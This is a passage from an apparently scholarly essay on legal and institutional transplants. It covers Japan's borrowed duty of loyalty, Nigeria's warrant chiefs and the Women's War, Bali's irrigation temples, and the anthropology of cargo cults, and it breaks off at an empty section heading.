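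The researchers sorted the countries themselves, with help on Latin America from a legal scholar, and they already knew which countries had prospered. Evidence of an informed choice is easier to find in the history of a country that prospered. When they tried other classifications, treating Mexico, Portugal and Spain as half receptive made the transplant effect slightly larger, and reclassifying Finland, Norway and the United States as receptive transplants changed little. These checks cover the cases the researchers doubted, and someone who sorted the countries without knowing their later history might have doubted others.

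Receptive countries may have had advantages besides familiarity with the law. Australia, Canada and New Zealand count as receptive because settlers brought English law with them, although the indigenous peoples whose land they took did not know it. The settlers also brought capital and trading connections, which could by themselves have improved the courts.

A country that is unreceptive to transplanted law at first can still benefit from it later. Singapore and Hong Kong are classed as unreceptive, but their English legal inheritance later helped them attract foreign investors and become financial centres.

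A whole country is a coarse unit for a theory about how people understand rules. In *Legal Families and the Birth, Growth and Death of a Corporate Law Rule*, McGinty followed one company-law rule that Japan and Ontario both happened to enact in the nineteenth century, and concluded that a country can receive a legal system without receiving its way of regulating a particular issue. Spamann (2009) found in *Contemporary Legal Transplants* that legal families still shape how legal texts spread from the countries at the centre of each family to those at its edge. This is compatible with the transplant effect, because the family may influence which text a legislature copies while local conditions determine what happens to it afterwards.

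### A duty of loyalty in Japan

A director who sells his own warehouse to the company he runs gains from a high price at the company's expense. American law deals with such conflicts through a duty of loyalty, which requires directors to put the company's interests before their own. A separate duty of care requires them to do the job competently.

Japan copied the duty of loyalty from American law in 1950, when the Allied occupation was introducing a good deal of that law. A new section of the Commercial Code told directors to obey the law, the company's articles and the shareholders' decisions, and "to carry out their work loyally in the interests of the corporation". In *Re-examining Legal Transplants*, Hideki Kanda and Curtis Milhaupt (2003) found that the duty was almost unused for decades before it came into use.

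The new duty went unused for so long partly because Japan already had rules for the man with the warehouse. Before 1950, he needed permission for the sale from the company's statutory auditor, who monitored the directors. After that, he needed it from the board. The civil code also required him to manage the company's affairs with the care of a faithful manager. Tamaruya (2023) recounts in *Japanese, East Asian, and Transnational Fiduciary Orders* that in the 1960s the courts read the older rules on conflicts of interest so broadly that the new duty added nothing.

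The Supreme Court took much the same view in 1970. A shareholder had challenged a company's political donation and argued that the 1950 section imposed a higher duty than the old one. The court said the section only clarified the existing duty of faithful management. Taoka (2019), in *Shaping and Re-shaping the Duty of Loyalty in Japanese Law*, doubts that this settled the question, because no director in the case had a conflict of interest and the court made the remark only to dismiss the shareholder's argument.

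The other reason is that those who could sue had little incentive to. A director owes the duty to the company, so the company would normally bring the case. But the boards of large Japanese companies consisted almost entirely of managers who had spent their careers at the same company, and they had little wish to sue a colleague. Many large companies also belonged to groups whose members held one another's shares and rarely interfered. An outside shareholder could sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, but any money recovered would go to the company rather than to the shareholder.

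To reduce the trade imbalance with Japan, American negotiators began pressing in 1989 for changes in how Japanese companies were run. A 1993 reform gave shareholders wider rights to inspect company books and made derivative suits easier to bring. Neither change required redefining the duty of loyalty. Kanda later examined how enforcement interacts with the content of legal rules, and this explanation depends on that interaction.

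The reform gave shareholders a cheaper way to complain and probably mattered, but it came soon after Japan's share and property prices collapsed, which gave them new losses to complain about. The history of this one duty cannot show how much the reform and the losses each contributed.

Courts came to use the duty of loyalty more often, but not with its American meaning. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that directors had breached both loyalty and care by financing another business when they could easily have discovered that it would be unable to repay. None of them had a conflict of interest, and an American lawyer would normally call this carelessness. Taoka describes the duty as notoriously vague since its introduction. A researcher who counted judgments that mention loyalty would therefore overestimate how often courts use it against self-interested directors.

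A country can be receptive to one foreign law and slow to use another. Japan is classed as receptive because its lawmakers studied foreign codes and chose among them between 1868 and 1899. The duty of loyalty, which Japan was slow to use, was introduced during a military occupation and overlapped with rules the country already had.

### Reading a rule that nobody invokes

A legal rule that nobody invokes in court may have failed, but it may also be dormant or so effective that nobody tests it. In 1980, somebody who searched Japanese judgments for the duty of loyalty could easily have concluded that the transplant had failed, without having ruled out the other two explanations.

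A dead rule stays unused even when people break it and the victims could easily sue. Lawyers may have forgotten it, or judges may refuse to apply it. A dormant rule is unused because something else is missing, such as an affordable lawsuit or a shareholder willing to bring one, and people start to use it once that is in place. A rule can also go unused because it works. If every director knows that a court will cancel a secret sale to his own company, directors may stop attempting such sales, and the courts will have no cases.

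Good behaviour alone does not show that the rule works. Few people fight duels now, but duelling might have died out even without a ban. Japanese directors may have been loyal to their companies because they expected to work there for life, or because the older rules already restrained them. To credit the 1950 duty with their behaviour, a researcher would need to find that self-dealing fell after 1950 in situations the older rules did not cover.

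The 1993 reform lowered the cost of suing, and shareholders' later use of the duty best fits the view that it had been dormant. Shareholders would have had little success with a dead duty even after the reform, and cheaper lawsuits should have uncovered few breaches if the duty had already been preventing most disloyal conduct. The fit is imperfect, because directors may have behaved worse in the late 1980s than in the 1950s, in which case a duty that once deterred them could have started to produce lawsuits.

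While the duty went unused, the older conflict-of-interest rules gave companies much of the protection that the Americans had meant it to provide. To judge whether a copied rule's purpose is being served, a researcher therefore has to look at other rules and customs as well as the rule itself.

This history supports Philipp Krause's argument that form can come before function, and it suggests how long function may take to follow. *Long Legal Transplants* (McGinty, 2022) describes Japan's reforms of directors' pay as another slow transplant, still under way after twenty years. But scholars studied the duty of loyalty partly because it came into use, and they have less reason to write about copied rules that never did. Japan also already had working courts and many experienced lawyers, and a copied company law may go unused for much longer in a country without them.

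### Whether law can move at all

Legal scholars disagree about whether the Americans brought a rule to Japan in 1950 or only its wording. The question became prominent after 1970. That year, Graziadei recounts, the International Academy of Comparative Law devoted part of its congress to the reception of foreign law.

In *Legal Transplants*, the legal historian Watson (1974) argued that law normally changes by borrowing and that, contrary to common belief, a society's law is not closely connected with the society itself. On his account, lawyers borrow because they have to argue from authority, and a respected foreign code has authority that a newly invented rule lacks. His evidence included the spread of Roman law across societies with very different economies.

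Codes of corporate governance are a more recent example from company law. Baum, in *Comparison of Law, Legal Transplants and International “Legal Fashion”*, calls them a "must have" and describes Germany as an early convert and Japan as a late one. The codes support Watson's view if countries adopt them at about the same time whatever their companies' problems, and count against it if each country waits until it has the problem that a code addresses.

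Colombia's legislators twice changed the rule on state approval for corporations with no recorded reason of their own, which fits Watson's account well. Berkowitz and colleagues use the same history to explain why copied law works badly. Both accounts can be right, because Watson mainly explains where rules come from, and a legislature can borrow a rule that nobody then uses.

Legrand (1997), in *The Impossibility of ‘Legal Transplants’*, argues that one country can copy only the words of another country's law. He opens by quoting Max Weber, who asks scholars to look for what is individual in each development instead of drawing parallels. Legrand says that a rule includes the meaning lawyers give it, and that this meaning "does not survive the journey from one legal culture to another". The Supreme Court's 1970 decision illustrates this, because judges trained in a different tradition read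 American words about loyalty as a restatement of a duty in their own civil code.

A persistent difference of this kind would support Legrand, especially if it remained after judges had studied the foreign cases. But his claim becomes trivial if even a small change of meaning shows that a transplant is impossible. Watson replied that he had long accepted that a borrowed rule differs from the original. He wrote that countries borrow rules, concepts and structures, not the spirit of a legal system. He thought he and Legrand were largely using "transplant" in different senses, which seems right.

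Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, criticizes both Legrand and Watson. He argues that Legrand cannot easily explain the many transfers between Western countries that went quickly and smoothly. Watson shows that lawyers like to borrow, but in Teubner's view he pays too little attention to the outside pressures that lead them to look for a foreign rule. Teubner also rejects the transplant metaphor, because it suggests that the receiving body must either reject the new organ or accept it unchanged. He prefers to call an imported rule an irritant, because it disturbs the law around it and both change as a result.

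Teubner's example is good faith, a principle of continental contract law that a 1993 European directive brought into British consumer law. A year earlier, British judges had called a duty to negotiate in good faith "unworkable in practice". Teubner expected British courts to give the phrase a new meaning, partly because British firms compete and make contracts differently from German ones. He predicted that attempts to unify European contract law would therefore create new differences.

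If a copied rule acted as an irritant, one would expect courts to have revised neighbouring rules too. The evidence from Japan is mixed. The duty of loyalty caused little visible disturbance for decades. The courts did broaden the older conflict rules in the 1960s, but this supports Teubner only if the judges were responding to the new duty. The 2008 decision is easier for him to explain, because it gave loyalty a meaning one would hardly expect from the duty's American model.

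An experiment could test some of these claims by having judges in Tokyo and in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, decide the same twenty disputes about directors. If their verdicts mostly matched, a shareholder could fairly say that the rule had been transferred, even if the judges reasoned differently. If the Tokyo judges consistently departed from the Americans and decided as Japanese courts had before 1950, Legrand's view would look stronger. Verdicts unlike either the American ones or the older Japanese ones would favour Teubner's view. The experiment would not test Watson's claim about where most law comes from, because that would require counting borrowed and home-grown rules over a long period.

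## Appointed chiefs in Nigeria and irrigation temples in Bali

The office of village chief that British officials introduced among the Igbo of south-eastern Nigeria had strong effects from the start, unlike the duty of loyalty that Japan copied from American law, which had almost no effect for decades. The officials gave selected men written warrants as chiefs, although most Igbo villages had never had a chief who could give orders. Development planners in Bali made the opposite mistake in the 1970s. They assumed a network of temples was purely religious, but farmers also used it to run their irrigation.

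### How Igbo villages made decisions

The political scientist Judith Van Allen described Igbo government in her article *Sitting on a Man* (1972; published in Spanish as *Sentarse sobre un hombre*, 2026). A village of several hundred people settled its affairs in an assembly, where any adult could speak as long as the others thought the speech worth hearing. After a long discussion, a few men withdrew to confer and came back with a decision, which the assembly could reject. An accepted decision became law only if people gradually came to obey it. Otherwise, they quietly evaded it until it lapsed.

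A good speaker with a record of helping others could lead a village, but, as Van Allen writes in her 1975 article *Aba Riots or the Igbo Women's War?*, there was "no political authority to issue commands". Only the head of a family compound could demand obedience, and only from the family.

Women had less money than men and less influence in the assembly, and in some areas they reportedly did not attend it. But they held their own meetings, later known as *mikiri*, from the English word "meeting". There they set market rules, heard complaints about husbands and organised strikes. In one village, the men ignored repeated requests to clear the path to the market, so the women stopped cooking until the men did. Every woman had to join in, because otherwise the men would have eaten at their brothers' houses.

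Igbo women could punish a man who mistreated his wife or let his cows eat the women's crops by "sitting on" him, also called "making war" on him. A crowd of them might gather outside his hut at night, where they danced, sang insulting songs about what he had done and banged on the hut with the pestles they used for pounding yams. In extreme cases they pulled off the roof. They stayed until he promised to behave, and other men did not interfere.

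Van Allen relies heavily on research from the 1930s, when these villages had already been under British rule for a generation. Customs also varied from place to place. Njoku (2005), in *Colonial Political Re-Engineering and the Genesis of Modern Corruption*, points out that some Igbo towns, such as Onitsha, had kings, although they too had to rule by consultation.

### What the warrant gave

Britain declared southern Nigeria a protectorate in 1900 and took about ten years to conquer it. Officials divided the Igbo country into Native Court areas, each combining villages that had never shared a government. They chose one man to represent each village and gave him a warrant that made him a member of the court. He was also the only link between the village and the District Officer, the British official in charge of the area, and had to make the village carry out the officer's orders.

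British officers tended to see chiefs everywhere. A report in The Gazette, the British government's journal, describes military campaigns near Owerri and Aba in the early 1900s, during which officers told "the chiefs" to stop punishing "their subjects" without a public trial in the new courts.

Van Allen traces the policy to Britain's experience of ruling northern Nigeria through its emirs. This cannot fully explain the policy, because Afigbo's standard history, *The Warrant Chiefs* (1972), starts in 1891, before Britain governed the north. Njoku thinks a shortage of British staff mattered more than any belief that all Africans had kings or chiefs.

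Some of the men the British appointed as chiefs already led their villages, but in many places the appointees were ambitious young men who had befriended the conquerors. Villagers obeyed them when they had no choice, knowing that the British would back these chiefs with force.

Before there were warrant chiefs, people stopped listening to an Igbo leader who became overbearing, and the women might tear the roof off his house if he wronged them. Only the colonial officer could dismiss a warrant chief, so the chief could ignore the village as long as the officer was satisfied. Villagers had difficulty complaining to the officer because they did not speak the same language. The court clerk who interpreted for them also kept the records and might have taken a bribe from the other side. After 1914, British officers no longer presided over the courts, which left the clerks largely in charge.

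Njoku reports that Afigbo found corruption and extortion among nearly all the warrant chiefs. They sold verdicts, imprisoned innocent people and seized property. Van Allen adds that some chiefs took wives without following the custom that let a woman refuse a suitor.

Kingdoms elsewhere in Nigeria had ways to restrain their rulers. In the Yoruba empire of Oyo, councillors could present a tyrannical king with an empty calabash, as a sign that he must go into exile or kill himself. The British appointed chiefs to rule the Igbo but gave the Igbo no similar way to restrain them.

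Igbo villagers avoided the Native Courts when they could, as the transplant effect would predict. But a warrant chief could force a case into court and fine people for breaking the rules.

### The Women's War

The colonial government wanted a direct tax to raise revenue. *Tax and Women*, drawing on Afigbo's history, explains that officials also wanted the tax to replace forced labour, which they considered wasteful and outdated. Igbo men were paying it by 1929. Then the price of palm products collapsed, but the tax stayed the same. At this point an assistant district officer started revising the records and began counting women's property too. Officials said that women would not have to pay, but the officials who first counted the men had told them the same thing.

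On 23 November 1929, Okugo, the warrant chief of Oloko, told a married woman named Nwanyeruwa to count her goats and sheep. She asked whether anybody had counted his mother, and the two seized each other by the neck. The women of Oloko had already agreed to act if anyone approached a woman for the count. They sent messengers to neighbouring areas, and women from all over Owerri Province came to protest at the district office. After several days, they got a written promise that they would not have to pay tax and that Okugo would be arrested. A court later sentenced him to two years in prison for assaulting women and spreading alarming news.

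News of this victory travelled through the market networks. Tens of thousands of women marched on the Native Court centres and demanded the chiefs' caps of office. They attacked sixteen courts and burned or broke up most of them. The women did not seriously injure anyone, but police and soldiers fired on them in two places and killed more than fifty.

The British called these events the Aba Riots, while the Igbo called them the Women's War. Van Allen argues that the women were "sitting on" the warrant chiefs in the traditional way, with the usual songs, noise and even damage to buildings, but on a far larger scale. Officials who thought they were watching a frenzied mob were astonished that nobody on their own side was badly hurt.

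The officials blamed a rumour about tax, and in some districts a promise that women would not pay was enough to send them home. But fear of a tax does not explain why many women also wanted the chiefs removed, or why some asked for women to sit in the Native Courts and for a woman to become District Officer.

In 1933, the government replaced the single chief with a large bench of judges, whom most villages could choose themselves, and redrew the court areas to follow older boundaries more closely. The reform protected women from the chiefs' extortion but did not restore women's political power. The new courts took over much of the assembly's business and had no place for strikes or for sitting on a man. In the studies of the 1930s, Van Allen found only one woman who had taken part in a Native Court.

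### Misfit and emptiness

The office of warrant chief was a misfitting institution, meaning one that changes a great deal but serves its purpose badly because it depends on something the society lacks. Ruling through chiefs depends on people who already accept one man's orders and can restrain him. Most Igbo villages did not accept such orders, and the warrant put the chief beyond the restraints they did have. An empty institution, such as the attendance scheme for nurses in Rajasthan once exemptions had become common, changes so little that people would hardly notice if it disappeared.

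The remedies also differ. Enforcing an empty rule may give it some effect, but giving a warrant chief more police would have made him more dangerous. Letting the village dismiss him might have helped.

A visitor in 1925 could easily have judged the system a success from its busy courts and obedient villages. It did work for the British up to a point, and Njoku argues that they were slow to reform it because the chiefs carried out their orders. But if its purpose was cheap control, it had failed at that too by the end of 1929, when the government needed troops to restore control.

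Other parts of Nigeria offer a rough comparison. According to *Groundwork of Nigerian History*, rule through chiefs worked better among the Yoruba, who had kings the British could recognise, and failed among the Urhobo of the Niger Delta, who had no such rulers. The Urhobo complained that the British had turned the collective authority of elders in assembly into the personal power of individual chiefs. Riots against taxation broke out in nearby Warri in 1927 and 1928. This supports the idea that the system failed where it did not fit local institutions, but there was also a rising among the Yoruba in 1916. British rule created discontent there by centralising power over towns that had been independent, so even a king with a traditional title could hold a partly foreign office.

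Two recent quantitative studies examine lasting effects, but neither settles the question for the warrant chiefs. Bolt, Gardner and colleagues (2021) collected data on local government across British Africa around 1950. They found that influential councils often constrained chiefs, and that chiefs ruled alone mostly in the few areas where rulers had been unconstrained before colonial rule. A warrant chief who ruled alone was therefore an exception to the later pattern. But the data come from about seventeen years after the 1933 reforms, so they cannot show what the original system did.

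*Where Local Kings Rule* (2019) is about parts of Nigeria that had centralised states before colonial rule. In areas whose leaders failed to cooperate with the later military regime, the regime invested less in public services, and people still have worse access to some of them. Most Igbo villages did not belong to a centralised state before colonial rule.

Njoku claims more directly that the warrant chiefs helped create today's corruption in Nigeria's public service. He supports this with history and argument, but Nigeria has since had oil money and military governments, which could also explain it. Researchers could test the claim by comparing villages where the warrant went to an established leader with similar villages where it went to an upstart. If Njoku is right, people in the second group should trust public officials less, or report paying more bribes.

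### Planting by the temple calendar

When the British appointed chiefs in Nigeria, they overlooked the women's meetings that already regulated markets and settled disputes, because they expected government to take the form of an office held by a man. Planners in Bali overlooked an irrigation authority for a similar reason, as planners in Nepal had overlooked the canals that farmers managed themselves.

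Balinese farmers have grown irrigated rice for about a thousand years. They belong to *subaks*, associations that share a water supply. Bali has about 1,200 of them, according to Plexus Institute's *Water Temples Sustain Intricate Systems* (2017), and temples mark the places where water rises or passes from one subak to the next. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing was preparing a thesis on texts in Balinese theatre when he began attending temple meetings. As Jasper recounts in *An Island Is Thinking*, Lansing expected to hear about ritual and some theology and was surprised by how much time the farmers spent on canal upkeep.

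The temple calendar coordinates when each subak plants its rice and rests its fields. Gandica and Chew (2021), in *Bali's ancient rice terraces*, describe two constraints on this timing. If too many subaks follow the same schedule, their demand for water peaks at the same time and some run short. But pests always have a field to live in if neighbours plant at different times. Flooding the fields after harvest removes the pests' habitat, but only if neighbouring farmers do it too. Coordinated breaks can hold pest losses to around 1 per cent, compared with more than half the crop when farmers plant continually.

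Suppose two villages on the same stream would each harvest 100 sacks of rice in perfect conditions. If they plant together, the lower village runs short of water and loses 20 sacks. If they plant at different times, both have enough water, but pests move between their fields and each village loses 15 sacks.

| Arrangement | Upper village (sacks) | Lower village (sacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Plant together | 100 | 80 |
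| Plant at different times | 85 | 85 |
| Plant together, with the upper village releasing more water | 90 | 90 |

The lower village would rather plant at a different time, and the upper village would then lose 15 sacks. But if the upper village gives up water worth 10 sacks, both villages do better than they would by planting at different times. The upper village controls the water, so it has a selfish reason to share it.

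On a real river, dozens of subaks have to solve this problem together. A group that plants at the same time may be too small to starve the pests, or so large that the stream cannot supply it. The best size depends on the rainfall and on how far the pests can travel.

### The Green Revolution

In the mid-1970s, the Indonesian government and the Asian Development Bank brought the Green Revolution to Bali. This was a programme to grow more food with new rice varieties, fertiliser and pesticides. Hinduism Today reported in *Bali's Water Temples Rescued by Computers* (1989) that the programme's scientists advised everyone to ignore the water temples. The new policy was to plant as often as possible.

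Farmers who left the temple schedule lost the shared break between crops. They had water shortages and pest outbreaks, and by the 1980s rice yields were falling. Some asked to return to the old schedule. According to the National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*, officials criticised them for being conservative.

This resembles an accidental ablation, since the temples remained but no longer set the planting dates. But the farmers had changed their seeds and chemicals at the same time. Some of the new varieties may have been more vulnerable to insects, and insecticides also kill the spiders that eat pests. A fairer test would compare subaks that grew the new rice on the temple schedule with neighbours that grew the same rice continuously.

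### The simulated subaks

Lansing began studying the temples' role in irrigation in 1983 and tried to persuade development officials that the rituals also managed the water and the pests, but the officials continued with their plan. In 1987, he and the ecologist James Kremer turned to a computer simulation, which they described in a 1993 article. It used historical rainfall to calculate the harvests that farmers would get under different degrees of coordination. In the simulation, coordination at the level of the temples produced the best harvests, far better than those under the government's policy.

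The simulation persuaded officials after the farmers had failed to. *Ritual as Feedback in Bali* reports that staff at the Asian Development Bank remained sceptical until they saw the model. Most published versions of this story come from Lansing's funders and admirers, who may give the computer too much credit, because officials could also see the failing harvests. Still, the farmers had been describing the same problem for years, and officials gave more weight to the simulation, which presented it in a form familiar to them.

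Lansing also used a simulation to study how the schedule could have arisen. The Long Now Foundation (2006) recounts that 172 simulated subaks first planted at random times, then tracked which of their neighbours did well. Within ten model years, they had settled into a balanced pattern like the one in Bali. Yields were highest when the subaks also tracked their neighbours' neighbours. When they mainly tracked distant subaks, the system became chaotic.

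In the simulation, at least, no king or engineer had to design the pattern. But later work with the original model found that the farmers' ability to organise themselves was sensitive to assumptions about how the pests behaved and how the farmers made decisions.

The simulated farmers reached a good schedule without gods or ceremonies, but real farmers may still need the temples. Lansing argued in *Priests and Programmers* that the rituals are themselves a basic ingredient in organising production. This is plausible, because real farmers have to agree on a planting date and keep to it even when one of them would gain by planting early. A ceremony gives everybody the same date, and a farmer who ignores it does so in front of his neighbours. The simulation cannot confirm this explanation. Evidence from places where the ceremonies have lapsed would help show how well planting stays coordinated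 without them.

In 2017, Lansing and colleagues looked for traces of the same process in the terraces. They sorted the fields into four stages (growing, harvested, flooded and drained) and measured the patches formed by neighbouring fields at the same stage. The patch sizes followed a power law, with many small patches, a few enormous ones and no typical size. The researchers then built a model based on evolutionary game theory, in which successful choices tend to spread. Farmers in the model chose when to plant, and suffered from pests or water shortages depending on what others chose. The model produced patches with a similar range of sizes.

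Milikich (2023), in *Utilizing Remote Sensing to Analyze Land Usage and Rice Planting Patterns*, considers the model seemingly accurate but not entirely conclusive. This is fair because many unrelated processes produce power laws, and the shape of the valleys may also limit how far a patch can spread. Gandica and Chew think it plausible that a thousand years gave the farmers time to reach the best arrangement, or nearly the best. The patch sizes are consistent with that idea but cannot show how much rice a different arrangement would have produced.

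The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich raised a different objection in 1999, arguing that the simulation made the temple system look like a product of nature and left out the politics. Balinese kings, Dutch colonial officials and the Indonesian state had all influenced irrigation, but the simulated farmers dealt only with water, pests and one another. Lansing published a reply, and in later work he has answered sceptics by pointing to the Green Revolution. He regards it as a real test of the model because it stopped the temples from managing water and pests.

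The failed harvests are good evidence that coordinated planting mattered, even allowing for the new seeds and chemicals. But they are not evidence against Helmreich's point about politics. A king could have imposed a schedule that protected the harvest, and that schedule could still have given some families more water than others.

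## Cargo cults and what anthropologists found in them

The physicist Richard Feynman made cargo cults the best-known example of copying without understanding. In *Cargo Cult Science*, a 1974 graduation address at Caltech, he described South Sea islanders who had seen aeroplanes land with supplies during the Second World War and wanted the same to happen again. They made runways, lit fires along the sides, and had a man sit in a wooden hut as the controller, with two pieces of wood on his head for headphones and bars of bamboo for antennas. "The form is perfect," Feynman said, but no planes landed.

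Feynman was criticising research in education and psychology that looked like science but lacked scientific honesty. He thought scientists should report everything that might make their results invalid. He praised Young, who tried in 1937 to train rats to enter the third door along a corridor from wherever they started. The rats instead went straight to the door where they had last found food. Young repainted the doors, disguised the smell of the food and covered the corridor, but the rats could still tell which door it was. They stopped finding the door only when he set the corridor in sand, because they had been recognising the sound of the floor. Feynman complained that later researchers ran rat experiments without using sand.

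Feynman was much less careful about the islanders. He named no island and gave no source, and his story differs in several ways from what anthropologists had been publishing for decades.

### Ghost ships at Vailala

The movements began well before the war. Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Cargo Cults* puts the number reported between 1860 and 1970 at up to 200. *Cargo cults* (Lindstrom, 2018) traces the name to November 1945, when a colonial resident named Norris Bird used it in the magazine *Pacific Islands Monthly*. He feared that the war, a more liberal administration and Christian teaching about equality would unsettle the people of New Guinea. *Kago* means goods or supplies in the region's pidgin languages. Anthropologists soon applied the term to earlier movements, including a famous one that began in 1919 around Vailala in Papua, which Australia then governed.

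People there expected a steamer to bring their dead relatives, along with tobacco, cloth, axes, knives and food. At first some also expected rifles to overthrow the whites. They put up flagpoles and houses called "offices" to receive messages from the dead. They decorated tables with flowers in bottles, as Europeans did, and men sat motionless with their backs to them. Some people shook, twitched and spoke a mixture of pidgin and nonsense syllables that they called German. They also gave up their old ceremonies and destroyed the objects that went with them.

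According to an early report, they said the spirits had told them that the flour, rice and tobacco belonged to the people of New Guinea, and that the white men had no right to any of it and would soon have to leave.

Most other evidence about Vailala comes from Francis Edgar Williams, the government anthropologist, who arrived in 1922, after the movement's peak. Kohn, in *A Text in Its Context*, shows how Williams's training and job affected what he wrote. In 1923 Williams described the movement as an illness and claimed that Papuans could not explain their rituals because they had nothing to explain. By 1934, when the movement was over and the local culture had survived, he thought the offerings and messages had "the markings of genuine ritual".

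Williams noted that the village of Orokolo resisted the movement while Arihave, a mile away, was a centre of it, but he did not try to find out why. Kohn points out that scholars with conflicting theories have all found support in Williams's texts. His account is fairly good evidence of what people did but much weaker evidence of their reasons.

### John Frum and the airstrips

In the late 1930s, people on Tanna, an island in what is now Vanuatu, began talking about a shadowy figure called John Frum. He told them to return to their original lands and to resume dancing and drinking kava, a mild drug that helped men commune with their ancestors. Presbyterian missionaries had tried to stop the kava drinking. Frum also predicted help from America, and in 1942 American forces landed in the archipelago and built bases, which gave his followers a reason to trust him.

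The colonial authorities jailed the movement's leaders, to little effect. Followers marched, drilled and danced through every Friday night, and in 1957 they raised two red flags that they had saved from American ammunition dumps. The broadcaster David Attenborough, who filmed them for a 1960 documentary, suggested to a leader that nineteen years was a long time to wait for John Frum. The man answered that Christians had been waiting two thousand years for Christ. Lindstrom reports that talk of cargo on Tanna moved over time from money and goods to local autonomy, and then to development projects.

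Some Melanesians did build airstrips, but not necessarily as imitations. ZME Science reprints the account of a European who asked villagers in New Guinea what their airstrip was for. They expected God to send tinned meat, rice, steel tools and a machine for making electric light, through their ancestors and then through Sydney. A ship would bring the goods to the port of Madang, and the airstrip would save everyone from having to carry them from there. The villagers were wrong about who would send the goods, but an airstrip is a sensible way to receive freight. In 1966, the Miyanmin people of New Guinea cleared an airstrip with hand tools. A patrol found it usable, and Baptist missionaries began landing every month with medicine and goods for a store.

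### The aeroplane made of bamboo

In the essay *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor*, Shirriff (2025) compared the popular story with early reports. He found that people expected ships much more often than planes, and that mock aeroplanes were extremely rare. His extensive search turned up only a few, including a "crude wooden airplane" in one New Guinea village, a plane-shaped storehouse and a small red model on Tanna.

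Imitation radios are better documented. In 1943, a patrol found a bamboo "wireless house" 42 feet across, with a rope aerial strung between two poles. The villagers were using it to await news that Jesus had returned, not to call down planes. They expected him to give them weapons against white rule.

Shirriff suspects that Feynman's runway with its fires came from a film. *Mondo Cane*, a 1962 film of shocking scenes from around the world, ends with islanders lighting torches beside a bamboo plane on a mountaintop. Many of its scenes were reportedly staged. A Los Angeles cinema showed the film two months before Feynman's address, but Shirriff cannot prove that Feynman saw it, and a popular book from 1974 with a similar scene is another possible source. Shirriff also found several articles about cargo cults that used a photograph of a straw aeroplane from a Japanese festival.

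### What the cargo meant

Lucy Mair, an early writer on the subject, took the desire for goods literally, writing in 1948 that the cults came from "hopeless envy" of Europeans' wealth. On that view, people who learned how factories work would give the cults up. Peter Lawrence's *Road Belong Cargo* (1964), a history of movements around Madang from 1871 to 1950, placed the cults within a wider set of beliefs. Many Melanesians held that producing anything took help from spirits as well as human work, so the ancestors who made crops grow could also be making tinned meat. They saw that Europeans in New Guinea could not repair complicated machines and had to ship them away. They concluded correctly that somebody elsewhere had made the machines, but were wrong to think the makers were ancestors.

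Peter Worsley's *The Trumpet Shall Sound* (1957) compared about sixty movements and explained them politically. A prophet who spoke for God or for all the ancestors could unite villages that had been enemies, because he did not depend on the spirits of any one clan. The villages had reason to resist, since planters had taken good land, employers could legally flog workers until 1919, and most people could pay the head tax only by working for Europeans.

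Later events gave Worsley's explanation some support. Paliau Maloat, who led a movement on the island of Manus after the war, won a seat in the territory's parliament in 1968. On New Hanover in 1964, islanders collected money to buy the American president, Lyndon Johnson. Officials thought this was a cargo cult, but the anthropologist Dorothy Billings later interpreted it as political theatre meant to embarrass the Australian administration.

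Kohn objects that Worsley searched Williams's text for signs of anticolonial protest and found what he was looking for. Protest or display also does not easily explain why believers ruined themselves. A newspaper reported in 1959 that 5,000 to 7,000 people in New Guinea had eaten their entire food reserve because they expected ships to bring more.

A third explanation is that people who sought cargo were demanding equal exchange. Kenelm Burridge, who did fieldwork in the Madang region in the 1950s, thought people wanted above all to be the moral equals of Australians who treated them as animals or children. In a story from the 1930s, God sent the cargo to Melanesians who had become Christians, but Europeans went through the ships' holds and changed the names on the crates. The people who told this story were accusing Europeans of theft. They lived in societies where exchange created obligations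 on both sides, and they saw Europeans take their labour and give little back.

The three explanations can all apply to one movement, since people could be wrong about factories and still be right that they were being cheated, but they imply different things about what would end it. Few new cults appeared after most of the colonies became independent in the 1970s, and several old ones turned into churches or political organisations, which favours the political explanation. But in 1974 the anthropologist Sackett proposed that cults arose at a middle distance from colonial centres, where people suffered interference without getting the goods or learning how Europeans did things. Those distances were shrinking in the same years, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

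None of these explanations makes cargo cults a case of isomorphic mimicry. A ministry can keep benefiting from an audit law that nobody applies, but villagers gained no goods from an empty storehouse and could see that it was empty. Around Kainantu, in the New Guinea highlands, people filled storehouses with stones, wood and leaves to represent European goods, rifles and letters, and gave up after about five years because no goods came. Believers elsewhere explained the failure away. Some, for example, decided that missionaries had removed the first pages of the Bible to hide the secret of getting the goods. Feynman saw the same habit among scientists. He described a parapsychologist who, when an effect kept disappearing, said that demanding a repeatable experiment was irrelevant.

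### A label for other people's mistakes

Lindstrom (1993), in *Cargo Cult*, studied the people who tell these stories. He argued that Western accounts of cargo cults are tragedies of thwarted desire, and that they fascinate readers who also want things they will never get. In *Even More Strange Stories of Desire* (2013), he collected newer uses of the term, including criticisms of Barack Obama's economic policy and of baseball teams that let a pitcher finish the game. He found that people apply the term to almost anything they disapprove of.

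Lindstrom's argument about desire is hard to test, because nearly every story is about somebody who wants something. A programmer who uses the term may just find it a memorable name for a common mistake. Lindstrom's examples do show that the term is mainly an insult and that most people who use it are not talking about Melanesia. In Melanesia, more than one political leader has had to deny being a cargo cultist, and Lindstrom warns that applying the label to movements against Indonesian rule in West Papua makes them easier to dismiss.

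Nancy McDowell went further in 1988 and argued that cargo cults do not exist as a category, because observers had picked a few features out of very different movements. Holger Jebens defended the term in 2004, arguing that the confusing reality behind it did not exist only in Western observers' minds. McDowell is right that John Frum's followers had little in common with the people at Vailala. The loose label may still help historians find movements to compare, as long as nobody treats it as an explanation.

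Shirriff wants programmers to drop the metaphor because the popular story is false, it makes a joke of colonial oppression, and the term has contradictory meanings. The *Jargon File*, a dictionary of programmers' slang, defined cargo-cult programming in 1991 as the ritual inclusion of code that serves no purpose, usually because it once got around a bug that nobody understood. Such a program still runs, whereas Feynman's cargo cult science does not work because something essential is missing.

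"Cargo cult" has contradictory meanings, so a programmer whose colleague applies the phrase to her code cannot tell from it whether to delete a line or add one. One reader replied to Shirriff that everyone understands the modern meaning, whatever happened in Melanesia, but this does not resolve the contradiction. Feynman's advice to scientists still holds, since it never depended on the islanders. The metaphor is a poor guide to how people copy, and experiments are a better one.

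### The box with a useless step

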